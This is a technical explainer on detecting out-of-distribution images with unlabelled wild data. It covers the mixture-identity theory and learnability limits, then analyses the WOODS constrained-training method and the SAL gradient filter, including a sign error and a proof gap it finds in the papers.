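In their experiments, Blanchard and colleagues used density estimates instead. They took 18 standard two-class datasets, treated one class as ID and the other as outliers, and ranked five methods by AUROC on each dataset. The table gives the average rank of three of the methods, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The hybrid adds artificial points, spread uniformly over the input space, to the wild sample. The version shown here adds one artificial point for every two wild points.

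| π | ID-only | ID against mixture | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.28 | **1.94** | 3.00 |
| 0.2 | 3.28 | 3.83 | **2.56** |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 4.00 | **2.28** |
| 0 | **1.89** | 4.39 | 2.89 |

By their test, two average ranks must differ by more than 1.30 to be significantly different. Wild data was significantly better than ID data alone at π = 0.5 and significantly worse at π = 0, where it contained no outliers. The differences at π = 0.1 and 0.2 are inconclusive.

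The gains depended strongly on dimension, which can't be seen from the averages. They were generally largest on datasets with at least 18 features, which is encouraging for images. On a dataset with 60 features, the ID-only method had an AUROC of 0.415, which is worse than guessing, while the mixture method reached 0.935 at π = 0.5 and 0.630 at π = 0.1. The samples were also very small. At π = 0.1, some of the wild sets had fewer than ten outliers, while an image experiment with 25,000 ID images in its wild data has about 2,800.

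### Can the wild data reveal π?

Learning a detector doesn't require knowing π, but calculating its false positive rate does. The value of π may not be identifiable from the data, because different values can produce exactly the same stream.

Suppose that a stream consists of 90 percent ID images and 10 percent house numbers. We could equally describe it as 80 percent ID images and 20 percent outliers, where half of the outliers are house numbers and the other half follow the ID distribution exactly. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish these descriptions. The detector in the earlier example accepts 86.3 percent of the stream under both, but its FPR is 8 percent under the first and 51.5 percent under the second. The second FPR is higher because it averages the 8 percent of house numbers that the detector accepts with the 95 percent it accepts of the outliers that look like ID images.

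Blanchard and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assuming that the outlier distribution contains no share of the ID distribution. Formally, P_out cannot be written as (1 − γ)Q + γP_in for any distribution Q and any γ above zero. They call such outliers *proper*. Under this condition, π is unique and equals the smallest share of outliers that could explain the difference between the wild data and the ID data.

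The mixture identity gives a simple bound on this share. FPR can't be negative, so A is at least (1 − π) · TPR, and therefore

π ≥ 1 − A/TPR

In the example, the bound is 1 − 0.863/0.95, or 9.2 percent, slightly below the true 10 percent. The bound equals π(1 − FPR/TPR), so it is tight when FPR is small relative to TPR. A stricter threshold can therefore help. If a detector accepted 60 percent of ID images and no outliers, A would be 54 percent and the bound would be exactly 10 percent. But a very strict threshold accepts few images, which makes the estimate of A/TPR noisy, so the choice of threshold has to balance tightness against noise.

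One can't estimate π this way and then use the same A and TPR to calculate FPR. The bound assumes that FPR is zero, so substituting the bound for π in the formula for FPR gives zero, however bad the detector is. Calculating FPR properly would require an estimate of π from another threshold or another source.

With an added margin for sampling error, the lower bound holds at a chosen level of confidence for any pair of distributions. If it is above zero, the operator can conclude that the stream contains outliers. Blanchard and colleagues also construct an estimator that converges to π if the outliers are proper, but with no guarantee of how fast. They prove that no useful upper bound on π can hold for all distributions when the ID data is continuous. Outliers can resemble ID data so closely that a finite sample won't reveal them, so the operator can't establish from samples alone that the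 stream contains none.

A lower bound on π still gives an upper bound on the share of flags that are wrong, because that share, (1 − π)(1 − TPR)/(1 − A), falls as π rises. In the example, the lower bound of 9.2 percent means that at most 33.2 percent of flags are wrong, and the true figure is 32.8 percent. Wild data can therefore guarantee a limit on wrong flags even where it can't guarantee one on missed outliers.

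### Positive-unlabelled learning

Learning from wild data is an instance of *positive-unlabelled learning*, a problem that statisticians and computer scientists were already studying before 2010. The learner has labelled examples of one class, the positives, and an unlabelled sample that contains both classes. When learning from wild data, the positive class is ID.

One family of methods starts by picking out unlabelled inputs that are very probably negative. It trains a classifier on these and the known positives, uses the classifier to revise the selection, and repeats. Blanchard and colleagues describe such algorithms as heuristic and sensitive to the initial choice of negatives. Other methods estimate the probability that an input is positive, which here would be

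P(ID | x) = (1 − π) · p_in(x)/p_wild(x)

Calculating this probability requires π. An image with a mixture ratio of 1.4 is ID with probability 64 percent if π is 0.1, but 57 percent if π is 0.2. Some of the methods that Blanchard and colleagues review assume that π is known, while one requires the two samples to be collected in a special way that makes π easy to estimate. Changing π rescales all the probabilities without changing their order, so a detector can work without π if its threshold is set by recall. But an operator who wants to minimise the total number of errors needs π, because it determines how much weight each kind of error should get.

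Unlabelled data also matters more here than in ordinary semi-supervised learning, where the learner has some labelled examples of every class. Blanchard and colleagues note that it typically improves the theoretical guarantees only slightly in that setting. When one class has no labels, the unlabelled sample is the only source of information about it.

### When the familiar part of the stream has changed

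The identity uses the same TPR for the labelled ID data and the ID images in the stream. The two rates can differ if the stream's ID images differ from the labelled ones.

Even a change in how often each class appears can cause this. Suppose a detector accepts 98 percent of trucks and 92 percent of dogs. Trucks and dogs are equally common in the labelled data, so its measured recall is 95 percent. If four fifths of the familiar images in the stream are dogs, its recall there is 93.2 percent. With π = 0.1 and a true FPR of 8 percent, the detector accepts 84.7 percent of the wild images, and the formula gives an FPR of −8 percent. An operator would know that a negative rate is wrong, but a smaller change might only make the detector look better than it is.

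Training can go wrong for the same reason. Dogs are more common in the stream than in the labelled data, so the surplus counts as evidence of outliers in the likelihood ratio, and the algorithm can reduce A by rejecting dogs.

Changes of appearance raise the same problem. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, describe a stream with three parts: ID images, images of known classes that have undergone covariate shift, and images of unknown classes. If π_c and π_s are the shares of the last two parts, and the detector accepts a share a of the covariate-shifted images, the identity becomes

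A = (1 − π_c − π_s) · TPR + π_c · a + π_s · FPR

The constraint on recall applies only to the first term. Rejecting a dog in fog reduces A by as much as rejecting a house number, so minimising A favours rejecting both. If π_c is 0.2 and π_s is 0.1, rejecting shifted images can reduce A by up to 0.2, while rejecting real outliers can reduce it by only up to 0.1. More data doesn't help, because A is the wrong quantity to minimise.

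### When ID and OOD inputs overlap

Some images could come from either distribution. A tightly cropped photograph of a truck's cab might belong to CIFAR-10's truck class or to CIFAR-100's pickup truck class. The identity still holds, and the likelihood ratio still gives the best rule, but that rule makes errors. If half of the outliers follow the ID distribution, every detector with 95 percent recall has an FPR of at least 47.5 percent.

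Overlap therefore limits what wild data can achieve, but it does not make the method invalid, and π can sometimes still be estimated. The outlier distribution can overlap with ID data and still be proper, as long as there are some kinds of ID image that it almost never produces.

### When the mixture lacks the outliers that appear later

The identity concerns only the outliers in the wild data. Training on a mixture of ID images and house numbers reduces the share of house numbers that the detector accepts, but the identity doesn't cover outliers absent from the mixture, such as cathedrals. If an image resembles nothing in either sample, p_in and p_wild are both close to zero at that image, and the data doesn't determine their ratio. The network still produces a score, which depends on how it extrapolates from the images it has seen.

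*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that must detect outliers after seeing only ID data. A method trained on wild data faces much the same problem with new outliers, unless the ones it trained on carry some information about them. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), considers a set of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions. The task is learnable if one algorithm approaches the lowest error its family of rules allows, for every pair in the set and at a common rate.

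If the set contains every possible pair, no algorithm can do this with any non-trivial family of rules. The main obstacle is overlap between ID and OOD data. Accepting images that appear in both reduces errors on ID data, while rejecting them reduces errors on OOD data, and the right balance depends on densities and proportions that the learner can't observe.

Ruling out overlap isn't enough to make the task learnable either. Fang and colleagues prove that it remains unlearnable over all non-overlapping pairs when the family of rules has finite VC dimension, can reject any given input, and includes rules that accept unlimited numbers of inputs. Neural networks of a fixed size usually have finite VC dimension. A finite ID sample leaves gaps, and the learner can't tell whether a gap would contain unseen ID images or outliers. Fang and colleagues also find that, for fully connected networks,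 learning over all such pairs is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that is little help in practice because there are 256^3,072 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

Fang and colleagues obtain their positive results by restricting which pairs of ID and OOD distributions can occur. If the pairs include only finitely many ID distributions and the input space is bounded, the task is learnable exactly when a *compatibility condition* holds: for each ID distribution, a single rule must be close to the best available both on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Such a rule may well exist for accepting CIFAR-10 images and rejecting house numbers and textures, but it may not if the possible outliers include arbitrary photographs of animals and vehicles. Fang and colleagues conclude that OOD detection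 is learnable for images when the outliers differ clearly in content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distributions. Even then, with no restriction on the family of rules, a lack of overlap between the ID and OOD distributions does not guarantee learnability, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The task is learnable if every outlier lies more than some known distance τ from every possible ID input. The learner can then accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject the rest, so it never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as the sample grows. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a similar result for non-overlapping distributions when either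 the ID or the OOD density is sufficiently smooth.

These results may explain why detectors often succeed despite the impossibility theorems, since benchmark outliers such as images of house numbers may be well separated from the ID images. But covering the ID data with small neighbourhoods can take an enormous sample when each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The explanation is more plausible for the features a trained network computes, where the data may be more compact and the gap between ID and OOD inputs wider. It is least plausible for near-OOD inputs, for which the gap may be tiny or absent.

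The hybrid method of Blanchard and colleagues offers some protection when outliers are missing from the unlabelled data, because it adds artificial outliers drawn uniformly from the whole input space. This is practical with a handful of features. But images drawn this way look like random noise, and few resemble the photographs that a detector is likely to confuse with ID data.

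## How does WOODS train a detector under constraints?

WOODS ("Wild OOD detection sans Supervision"), which Katz-Samuels and colleagues presented at ICML in 2022, applies the principle of the previous section to a neural network. It also requires the network to remain a good classifier, which Blanchard and colleagues had not considered.

### The objective and its two constraints

The detector and the classifier share one network. WOODS looks for network weights that

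minimise the share of wild images accepted as ID, subject to

- share of labelled ID images rejected ≤ α
- classification loss on labelled ID images ≤ τ

Katz-Samuels and colleagues set α to 0.05, which corresponds to 95 percent recall. They start from a network that already classifies the ID classes, as a deployed system would, and set τ to twice its loss.

The first constraint, together with the mixture identity, makes the share of wild images accepted a proxy for the share of outliers accepted. The second prevents training from reducing the classifier's accuracy to improve detection.

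### Smooth costs built on the energy

Gradient descent can't minimise a count, because a tiny change in the weights usually moves no image across the threshold, so the count stays the same and its gradient is zero. WOODS therefore replaces the counts with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

The score is the energy E(x), and the detector rejects an image when E(x) is above zero. With a positive slope w, which the network learns, the costs are

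- labelled ID image: σ(w · E(x))
- wild image: σ(−w · E(x))

A labelled ID image has a small loss when its energy is well below zero, and a wild image has a small loss when its energy is well above zero. As w increases, the losses get closer to a simple count of the ID images with energy above zero and the wild images with energy below zero.

A positive energy requires the exponentiated logits to sum to less than 1. A hundred-class network that gives an image a logit of 0 for every class has an energy of −log 100, or −4.6, and accepts the image despite having no idea what it shows. To reject it, the network must lower all hundred logits together. The table illustrates this with the three-class example from the first section and w = 1:

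| Logits | Energy | Cost if labelled ID | Cost if wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | −6.02 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 2, −2, −3 | −2.02 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| −1, −5, −6 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities and the classification loss unchanged, so WOODS can use this shift for detection without changing the classifier's predictions. The last layer can produce the shift by adding the same vector to the weights of every class.

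WOODS can change an image's energy without changing its softmax probabilities. Outlier Exposure (OE) can't, because its outlier term acts directly on those probabilities. Both methods wrongly treat in-distribution (ID) images in the wild data as outliers, but in WOODS this mainly affects the images' energy, and training on the labelled ID images counteracts it.

The smooth ID constraint is looser than the count it replaces. Every rejected ID image has a loss of at least 0.5, so an average loss of 0.05 guarantees only that the detector rejects no more than 10 percent of the labelled images. This doesn't distort a published FPR95, which uses a threshold set after training, but an operator who keeps the trained boundary at zero energy has to measure its recall.

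Katz-Samuels and colleagues took the sigmoid loss from VOS, an earlier method that trains on artificial outliers. They prefer it to the energy loss of Liu and colleagues, which needs two hand-tuned margins.

### The signs in equation 9

Anyone implementing WOODS from the paper will find that equation 9, the smooth version of the task, conflicts with the counting problem printed just before it. The counting problem penalises wild images with energy at or below zero and ID images with energy at or above zero. Equation 9 instead gives a wild image a loss of σ(w · E) and an ID image a loss of σ(−w · E), the reverse of the losses above.

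The two versions agree only if w is negative. With w = 1, the printed version would give a wild image with an energy of −6.02 a loss of 0.002. That is close to the minimum, although the detector accepts the image, and training would push other wild images towards acceptance too.

The likely cause is a missing minus sign. The paper defines E as log Σ exp(fᵢ) but then describes ID data as having negative energy. Without the minus sign, a higher value means "more ID-like", and the printed losses are correct for a positive w. In their slides, Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe the score as "higher for ID samples". The signs in their theoretical result, Proposition 3.1, agree with the losses given above. Bai and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original paper, restate WOODS with the minus sign restored to the energy, and their version also agrees with those losses.

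The slip may not have affected the experiments, because w is learnable and can take either sign. The pytorch-ood library implements the method by Bai and colleagues, which extends WOODS with a margin. In the library's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.scone*, a learned linear layer acts on log Σ exp(fᵢ), and the layer's slope has to become negative for ID images to end up with low energy.

However, the losses don't enforce that direction. If w had the opposite sign, the network could achieve low losses by giving ID images high energy and outliers low energy, and a detector using the raw energy would then rank images backwards. A pre-trained classifier usually starts with lower energy on ID images, which favours the intended direction. It is still safer to keep w positive in the corrected formula, or to check its sign after training.

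### Why not use a fixed weight?

A simpler method would add the two detection errors with a fixed weight λ:

share of wild images accepted + λ · share of ID images rejected

Suppose the detector could implement any rule at all. Accepting an image x adds p_wild(x) to this sum, and rejecting it adds λ · p_in(x), so the best rule rejects x when p_wild(x)/p_in(x) is above λ. Replacing the mixture ratio with its formula from the previous section gives the condition

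p_out(x)/p_in(x) > (λ − 1 + π)/π

With λ = 1.2 and π = 0.5, the detector rejects images that are more than 1.4 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the in-distribution. The factor rises to 3 at π = 0.1 and 21 at π = 0.01, so the same weight gives a different recall on each stream. If the weight is below 1 − π, the best rule rejects everything. A weight of 0.8 is therefore usable at π = 0.5 but not at π = 0.1.

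The right weight thus depends on π, which the operator doesn't know, and on how much the two distributions overlap. With a constraint, the operator specifies the recall directly and the training procedure finds the weight.

*Position* (2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, argues more generally that training with fixed penalties solves a substitute for the problem people care about. It proposes the Lagrangian approach instead, which replaces the fixed coefficients with multipliers that adapt during training. Researchers have used this approach to make ImageNet networks sparse and to enforce fairness across 100 sub-groups.

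WOODS still has settings to tune. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tried six combinations of two settings for WOODS, and three fixed weights each for OE and the energy method. The WOODS settings control how training approaches the constraint, not how many ID images the detector should reject.

### The augmented Lagrangian loop

WOODS enforces its constraints with the *augmented Lagrangian method*, an optimisation technique from 1969. Let u be the amount by which a cost exceeds its limit. For the ID constraint, u is the average ID cost minus α, so it is negative when the constraint holds with room to spare. The method adds a penalty to the loss:

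ψ(u, λ) = λu + (β/2)u² if λ + βu ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2β) otherwise

Here λ is the *multiplier* and β is the *penalty parameter*. The full loss is the average wild cost plus one such penalty per constraint, each with its own λ and β.

The slope of ψ with respect to u is λ + βu, or zero if λ + βu is negative. At each step, the network trains as if the constrained loss were weighted by this slope, so the constraint has no influence when the slope is zero.

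Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw 128 labelled ID images and 128 wild images. At π = 0.1, about 13 of the wild images are outliers.
2. Compute the full loss on these images and adjust the network by gradient descent, leaving λ and β alone.
3. At the end of an epoch, measure both constrained costs on the labelled ID data. Then update each multiplier by adding a step size times u. If λ + βu is negative, shrink the multiplier towards zero instead.
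4. If a cost exceeds its limit by more than a tolerance, multiply that constraint's β by a growth factor.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.05, growth factors of 1.1 and 1.5, and step sizes of 0.1, 1 and 2. (Their printed algorithm takes the gradient in step 3 with respect to the network weights, but their text and the code in pytorch-ood make clear that it should be with respect to the multiplier.)

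Here is an invented run for the ID constraint, starting from λ = 1 and β = 2, with a step size of 1 and a growth factor of 1.5:

| Epoch | Average ID cost | u | New λ | New β | Weight at this u after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.07 | 3 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 3 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 1.08 | 3 | 1.02 |

Before the first update, the weight at u = 0.07 is 1.14. The violation in the first epoch raises both λ and β. The violation in the second epoch is within the tolerance, so only λ rises. In the third epoch, the cost is below its limit and the weight falls, which lets the detector reject more wild images.

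The multiplier λ gives the constraint weight even when the violation is zero. If λ were always zero, the weight would be βu, where β is the penalty parameter, and the constraint could have weight only while the network violated it. Keeping a weight of 1 with a violation of 0.01 would require β = 100, and smaller violations would require larger values. A large β makes the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. This problem, called ill-conditioning, slows gradient descent or makes it unstable.

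Katz-Samuels and colleagues reject using multipliers alone because that method is specific to convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one. However, their description of the augmented method also assumes convex functions. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the procedure is a sensible heuristic here but does not guarantee the best solution.

Small batches add another approximation. Because ψ is convex in u, its average over batches is at least as large as its value for the whole dataset. The excess is about β/2 times the variance of the batch's average ID loss. When the average ID loss is 0.05, that variance is at most 0.0004 for batches of 128, so the excess is negligible at β = 3. But after 20 increases by a factor of 1.5, β would be more than 3,000 times larger, and the excess would matter.

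The classification constraint, by contrast, starts with a limit of twice the initial loss. Because pytorch-ood also starts both multipliers at zero, the penalty on the classification loss is flat at first and contributes no gradient. The classifier can get somewhat worse before the constraint begins to correct it, whereas in OE the classification loss influences every step.

### What Proposition 3.1 guarantees

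The sigmoid suits wild data because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so the two costs of any image add up to 1. The mixture identity therefore holds for the smooth costs as well as for counts:

average wild cost = π · (average outlier cost) + (1 − π) · (1 − average ID cost)

Using this, Katz-Samuels and colleagues extend the guarantee of Blanchard and colleagues from counts to costs that a network can minimise. Suppose that training finds the exact solution of the smooth problem on n labelled and m wild images, with slightly relaxed limits. Proposition 3.1 states that, for a two-class classifier and with probability at least 1 − δ,

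- average outlier cost ≤ lowest achievable + (c₁/π)(ε_n + ε_m)
- average ID cost ≤ α + c₂ε_n
- classification loss ≤ τ + c₃ε_n

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. These are averages over the underlying distributions, so the result covers new images and not just the training sample. It requires that some choice of weights reaches the lowest outlier cost while using the whole ID allowance and meeting the classification limit.

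The error term ε_k has two parts. One is √(2 log(6/δ)/k), which shrinks as the number of images k grows. The other is twice the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how closely the available functions can follow random labels of +1 and −1 on k images. The complexity is small when the functions are restricted, for example to linear functions of limited size. Katz-Samuels and colleagues say that the bound approaches the optimum if the complexity shrinks fast enough as k grows.

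For deep networks, it may not decay at any realistic sample size. A large network can often fit completely random labels. If its score can reach +1 or −1 on every training image to match those labels, the complexity is 1 and ε_k is above 2. The bound is then uninformative, because a sigmoid cost cannot exceed 1.

The first part alone is large at the scale of the experiments. With 25,000 images in each sample and δ = 0.05, ε_n + ε_m is at least 0.039. Dividing by π = 0.1 gives at least 0.39, before multiplying by c₁. Proposition 3.1 therefore supports the choice of objective well, but it can't explain why a trained network reaches a low error rate.

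### WOODS-alt

In WOODS, the class logits have to serve both classification and detection. WOODS-alt gives detection its own output. Katz-Samuels and colleagues attach a small network to the classifier's penultimate layer, whose features also feed the class logits. The small network has one hidden layer of 300 units and a single output g(x), and a higher g(x) means "more OOD-like". The training loop is the same, but the costs are

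- labelled ID image: max(1 + g(x), 0)
- wild image: max(1 − g(x), 0)

These *hinge* losses are zero when g is at or below −1 for a labelled ID image, or at or above 1 for a wild one. If the detector rejects images with g above zero, every rejected ID image has a loss greater than 1. An average ID loss of 0.05 therefore guarantees that the detector rejects fewer than 5 percent of the labelled images, a tighter limit than the sigmoid gives.

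The theory fits WOODS-alt less well. The two hinge losses of an image add up to 2 when g is between −1 and 1, but to 4 when g is −3, so the mixture identity no longer holds exactly for these losses, and Proposition 3.1 doesn't cover them. Wild ID images also have more influence under the hinge than under the sigmoid. The sigmoid is nearly flat for an image with very low energy, so that image has almost no effect on training, while the hinge has the same slope for every wild image with g below 1.

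### Results with seen outliers

Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested both versions in the seen-outlier setting. They trained a 40-layer image network, Wide ResNet-40-2, with 25,000 labelled ID images and π = 0.1. They used 70 percent of each outlier dataset for training and validation and the rest for testing. They trained OE on the same mixture, treating all of it as outliers. The FPR95 figures below are percentages averaged over SVHN, LSUN-Resize, LSUN-Crop, Textures and Places365.

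| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | ID accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ID-only method | 59.63 (Mahalanobis) | 17.36 (CSI) | 94.17 (CSI) |
| OE | 18.89 | 7.38 | 94.07 |
| WOODS | 11.53 | 3.77 | **94.84** |
| WOODS-alt | **7.80** | **2.76** | 94.71 |

Mahalanobis scores an image by how far its features lie from the averages of the known classes, and CSI trains with a self-supervised loss. The gap between these methods and WOODS is 48 percentage points on CIFAR-100, but they were trained only on ID data, without the outliers. OE is a more informative comparison because it was trained on the same data as WOODS. The average FPR95 of WOODS is 39 percent lower than that of OE on CIFAR-100 and 49 percent lower on CIFAR-10.

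The improvement did not lower classification accuracy. On CIFAR-10, WOODS matches the 94.84 percent accuracy of the network trained only to classify, while OE is about three quarters of a percentage point lower. This fits the argument that shifting all the logits by the same amount can separate outliers without changing the predictions.

The error rates behind these averages vary widely between outlier sources. On CIFAR-10, WOODS accepts at most 0.22 percent of the outliers from SVHN and each of the two LSUN sets, and OE accepts less than 2 percent. WOODS gains most of its advantage over OE on Textures (5.95 against 10.42 percent) and Places365 (12.49 against 23.47 percent). On CIFAR-100, nearly all of WOODS-alt's error comes from Textures and Places365, and its average over the other three sources is about 0.1 percent.

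It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the constraints, because WOODS also differs from OE in its score and loss. The energy method of Liu and colleagues is closer to WOODS, since it also acts on the energy but uses a fixed weight. Trained on the same CIFAR-10 mixtures, it had an average FPR95 of 8.52 percent, with a standard error of 3.5 points over five runs. Its FPR95 was 4.95 ± 4.5 on SVHN and 5.04 ± 4.9 on LSUN-Resize.

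A standard error almost as large as the average could mean that one run in five failed and the other four were near zero. WOODS had a standard error of only 0.2 points on its overall average. This suggests that constrained training is more reliable, but the margins in the energy loss could also explain the difference. Training with WOODS's own sigmoid losses at several fixed weights would separate the two explanations. The comparison between WOODS and WOODS-alt has a similar limit, because they differ in both architecture and losses.

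To check whether training met the ID constraint, Katz-Samuels and colleagues plotted the average sigmoid loss on ID images minus α over the epochs. The difference fell to zero within the tolerance of 0.05. This test is loose because α is itself 0.05, so an average loss of 0.10, twice the limit, would pass. Since each rejected image has a sigmoid loss of at least 0.5, that average could in principle mean that the detector rejects up to 20 percent of ID images at its trained boundary. The plot shows that the training procedure controls the ID loss, but it doesn't establish 95 percent recall.

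## How does SAL pick out likely outliers before training?

WOODS treats every wild image as an outlier and relies on constraints to limit the resulting errors on ID images. SAL ("Separate And Learn"), which Du and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2024, first filters most of the ID images out of the wild data. It then trains a binary classifier to distinguish the remaining candidate outliers from labelled ID images. Blanchard and colleagues had described this two-stage approach to positive-unlabelled learning as heuristic, but Du and colleagues try to prove that their selection is accurate.

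### The filter, step by step

The filter uses the gradient of each image's loss, which measures how the loss would change if each network weight changed slightly. A long gradient means the network would have to change a lot to fit the image. A trained classifier already fits most ID images, so their gradients should be short.

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID images.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each labelled image, using its correct label, and average these gradients. The result is the *reference gradient*.
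3. Compute the gradient for each wild image. Wild images have no labels, so use the class that the classifier predicts.
4. Subtract the reference gradient from each wild gradient.
5. Find the direction along which these differences are most spread out from zero. This is the unit vector v that gives the largest sum of squared projections, and it is the *top singular vector* of the matrix of differences.
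6. Score each wild image by its squared projection on v:

s(x) = ⟨g(x) − ḡ, v⟩²

7. Choose a cut-off T so that a high share of labelled ID images, such as 95 percent, score below it. The wild images above T are the candidate outliers.

Here g(x) is the gradient for image x and ḡ is the reference gradient. None of the steps uses π. In their experiments, Du and colleagues group the wild images by predicted class and compute a separate reference gradient and v for each class.

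### An example with two weights

Suppose the network has only two weights, so that each gradient is a pair of numbers, and the reference gradient is (0.1, 0.1). The wild data consists of four ID images and three outliers, all invented:

| Image | Gradient | After subtraction | Projection on v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID 1 | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.0) | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ID 2 | (0.0, 0.3) | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.00 |
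| ID 3 | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.0, −0.2) | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| ID 4 | (−0.1, 0.0) | (−0.2, −0.1) | −0.22 | 0.05 |
| Outlier 1 | (1.7, 1.3) | (1.6, 1.2) | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Outlier 2 | (1.3, 1.0) | (1.2, 0.9) | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Outlier 3 | (−0.5, 0.9) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gradients of the first two outliers are the longest and point the same way, so they determine v, which is (0.8, 0.6). With a cut-off of 0.1, the filter keeps these two outliers and no ID images.

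The filter misses the third outlier, even though its gradient after subtraction is more than four times as long as any ID gradient. That gradient is perpendicular to v, so its projection is zero. The filter therefore works best when outlier gradients lie along the same line. They may point in opposite directions, because squaring the projection removes its sign.

Outliers may also be too rare to determine the direction of v. Suppose the ID gradients vary mainly along one direction, with an average squared length of a, and the outlier gradients vary along a perpendicular direction, with an average squared length of b. Then v points along the outlier direction only if πb is greater than (1 − π)a. So b must be more than 9 times a at π = 0.1, and more than 99 times a at π = 0.01.

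### Which images have long gradients?

Du and colleagues don't use all the network's weights. They compute gradients for a single late layer, which earlier work had found to be the most informative for OOD detection. If that layer turns the features h into logits, the gradient for the weights of class i is

(pᵢ − 1) · h if i is the predicted class, and pᵢ · h otherwise

where pᵢ is the softmax probability of class i. The length of the gradient is therefore the length of h multiplied by a factor that depends only on the probabilities. For the probabilities 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007 from the first section, this factor is 0.03. For a less certain prediction of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is 0.73, about 24 times as large.

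This explains why the filter finds many outliers, but also why it can miss some. If the classifier labels a house number "truck" with a probability close to 1, the gradient is short and the filter will probably miss the image. The score contains more information than confidence alone, because it also depends on the size and direction of the features, but overconfidence can still cause errors, as it does with the maximum softmax score.

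SAL needs to use the predicted label because, with 100 classes, a random label would be wrong 99 times in 100, so even ordinary ID images would have large gradients. When Du and colleagues tried random labels with CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 rose from 1.88% to 57.39%.

### Training on the selected images

The second stage starts from the trained classifier and adds one linear layer with a single output, which reads the penultimate features. The output should be positive for ID images and negative for outliers. Ideally, training would minimise

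share of labelled ID images with output ≤ 0 + share of candidate outliers with output > 0

As in WOODS, a sigmoid replaces these counts so that gradient descent can work. Du and colleagues add the usual classification loss, weight the detection loss by 10, and train for another 100 epochs. At test time, the new output is the detection score.

The loss includes a separate average for each set, so the few thousand candidates have as much total weight as the 25,000 labelled ID images. Training doesn't limit how many ID images the detector rejects or how far the classification loss can rise. SAL relies on the filter to make such limits unnecessary.

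### The three theorems

Du and colleagues analyse the simpler version of the filter, which has one reference gradient and one v for all classes. They make several assumptions:

- The loss is never negative and is *smooth*, so that moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most B times that distance.
- The weights stay within a fixed distance of a starting point, which keeps losses and gradients bounded.
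- The predicted label gives a loss no higher than any other label would. This is true of cross-entropy.
- The wild data differs enough from the ID data. For any weights that classify ID images well, the average gradients of the two distributions, computed with predicted labels, must be more than a distance ζ apart.
- Both samples are large compared with d, the number of weights.

The bounds also depend on the *optimal ID risk* R, the lowest average loss that any permitted weights achieve on the ID distribution. R must be small compared with ζ².

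**Theorem 1** bounds the filter's two error rates. With probability at least 0.9,

- share of wild ID images kept ≤ 8BR/T + sampling error
- share of outliers missed ≤ max(0, 1 − Δ/π) / (1 − T/M) + sampling error

Here M is the upper limit on the score, and Δ is 0.98η²ζ² − 8BR for some constant η between 0 and 1. The sampling errors shrink with the square root of the sample sizes, but those in the second bound also grow as π falls.

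The first bound follows from smoothness. If a smooth loss is close to zero, its gradient must be small, because otherwise a small step downhill would make the loss negative. ID images therefore have a low average score when their loss is low. By Markov's inequality, the share of ID images that score above T is at most their average score divided by T. For example, if the average is 0.02 and T is 0.5, the filter keeps at most 4 percent of ID images.

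For the second bound, the average wild score is at least roughly ζ², because v captures at least as much spread as the direction in which the two average gradients differ. ID images contribute little to this average, so most of it comes from the outliers. The outliers are only a share π of the data, so their average score must be at least about Δ/π.

**Theorem 2** gives a condition under which the main term in the second bound is zero:

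ζ ≥ 2.011 · √(8BR) + 1.011 · √π

**Theorem 3** concerns the trained detector. Let e be the main term for missed outliers in Theorem 1, and let L be the largest possible value of the detection loss. With probability at least 0.89 and a suitable cut-off, the detector's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable by at most

3.5Le/(1 − e) + 9(1 − π)LBR / [π(1 − e)T] + sampling error

The first term reflects the outliers that the filter misses, and the second the ID images that it keeps. The factor (1 − π)/π in the second term is 9 at π = 0.1 but 99 at π = 0.01, so these ID images matter much more when outliers are rare.

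### A gap in the proof

The proof of the second bound in Theorem 1 contains a scaling error. Du and colleagues want to show that a high average score implies that a large share of outliers score above T. They divide every score by M so that the scores lie between 0 and 1, but then use the original average instead of dividing it by M too.

The difference matters whenever M is greater than 1. Suppose the maximum score is 4, a quarter of the outliers score 4, and the rest score 0, so the average outlier score is 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter misses 75 percent of the outliers, but the published inequality implies that it misses none.

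The corrected bound, without sampling error, is

share of outliers missed ≤ (M − average outlier score) / (M − T)

It approaches zero only when the average outlier score approaches the maximum. Theorem 3 relies on the uncorrected version, so its proof doesn't hold when M exceeds 1. Theorem 2 remains true because it only gives a condition under which the published main term is zero. But when M exceeds 1, a main term of zero no longer guarantees that the filter misses few outliers. The bound on ID images in Theorem 1 is unaffected.

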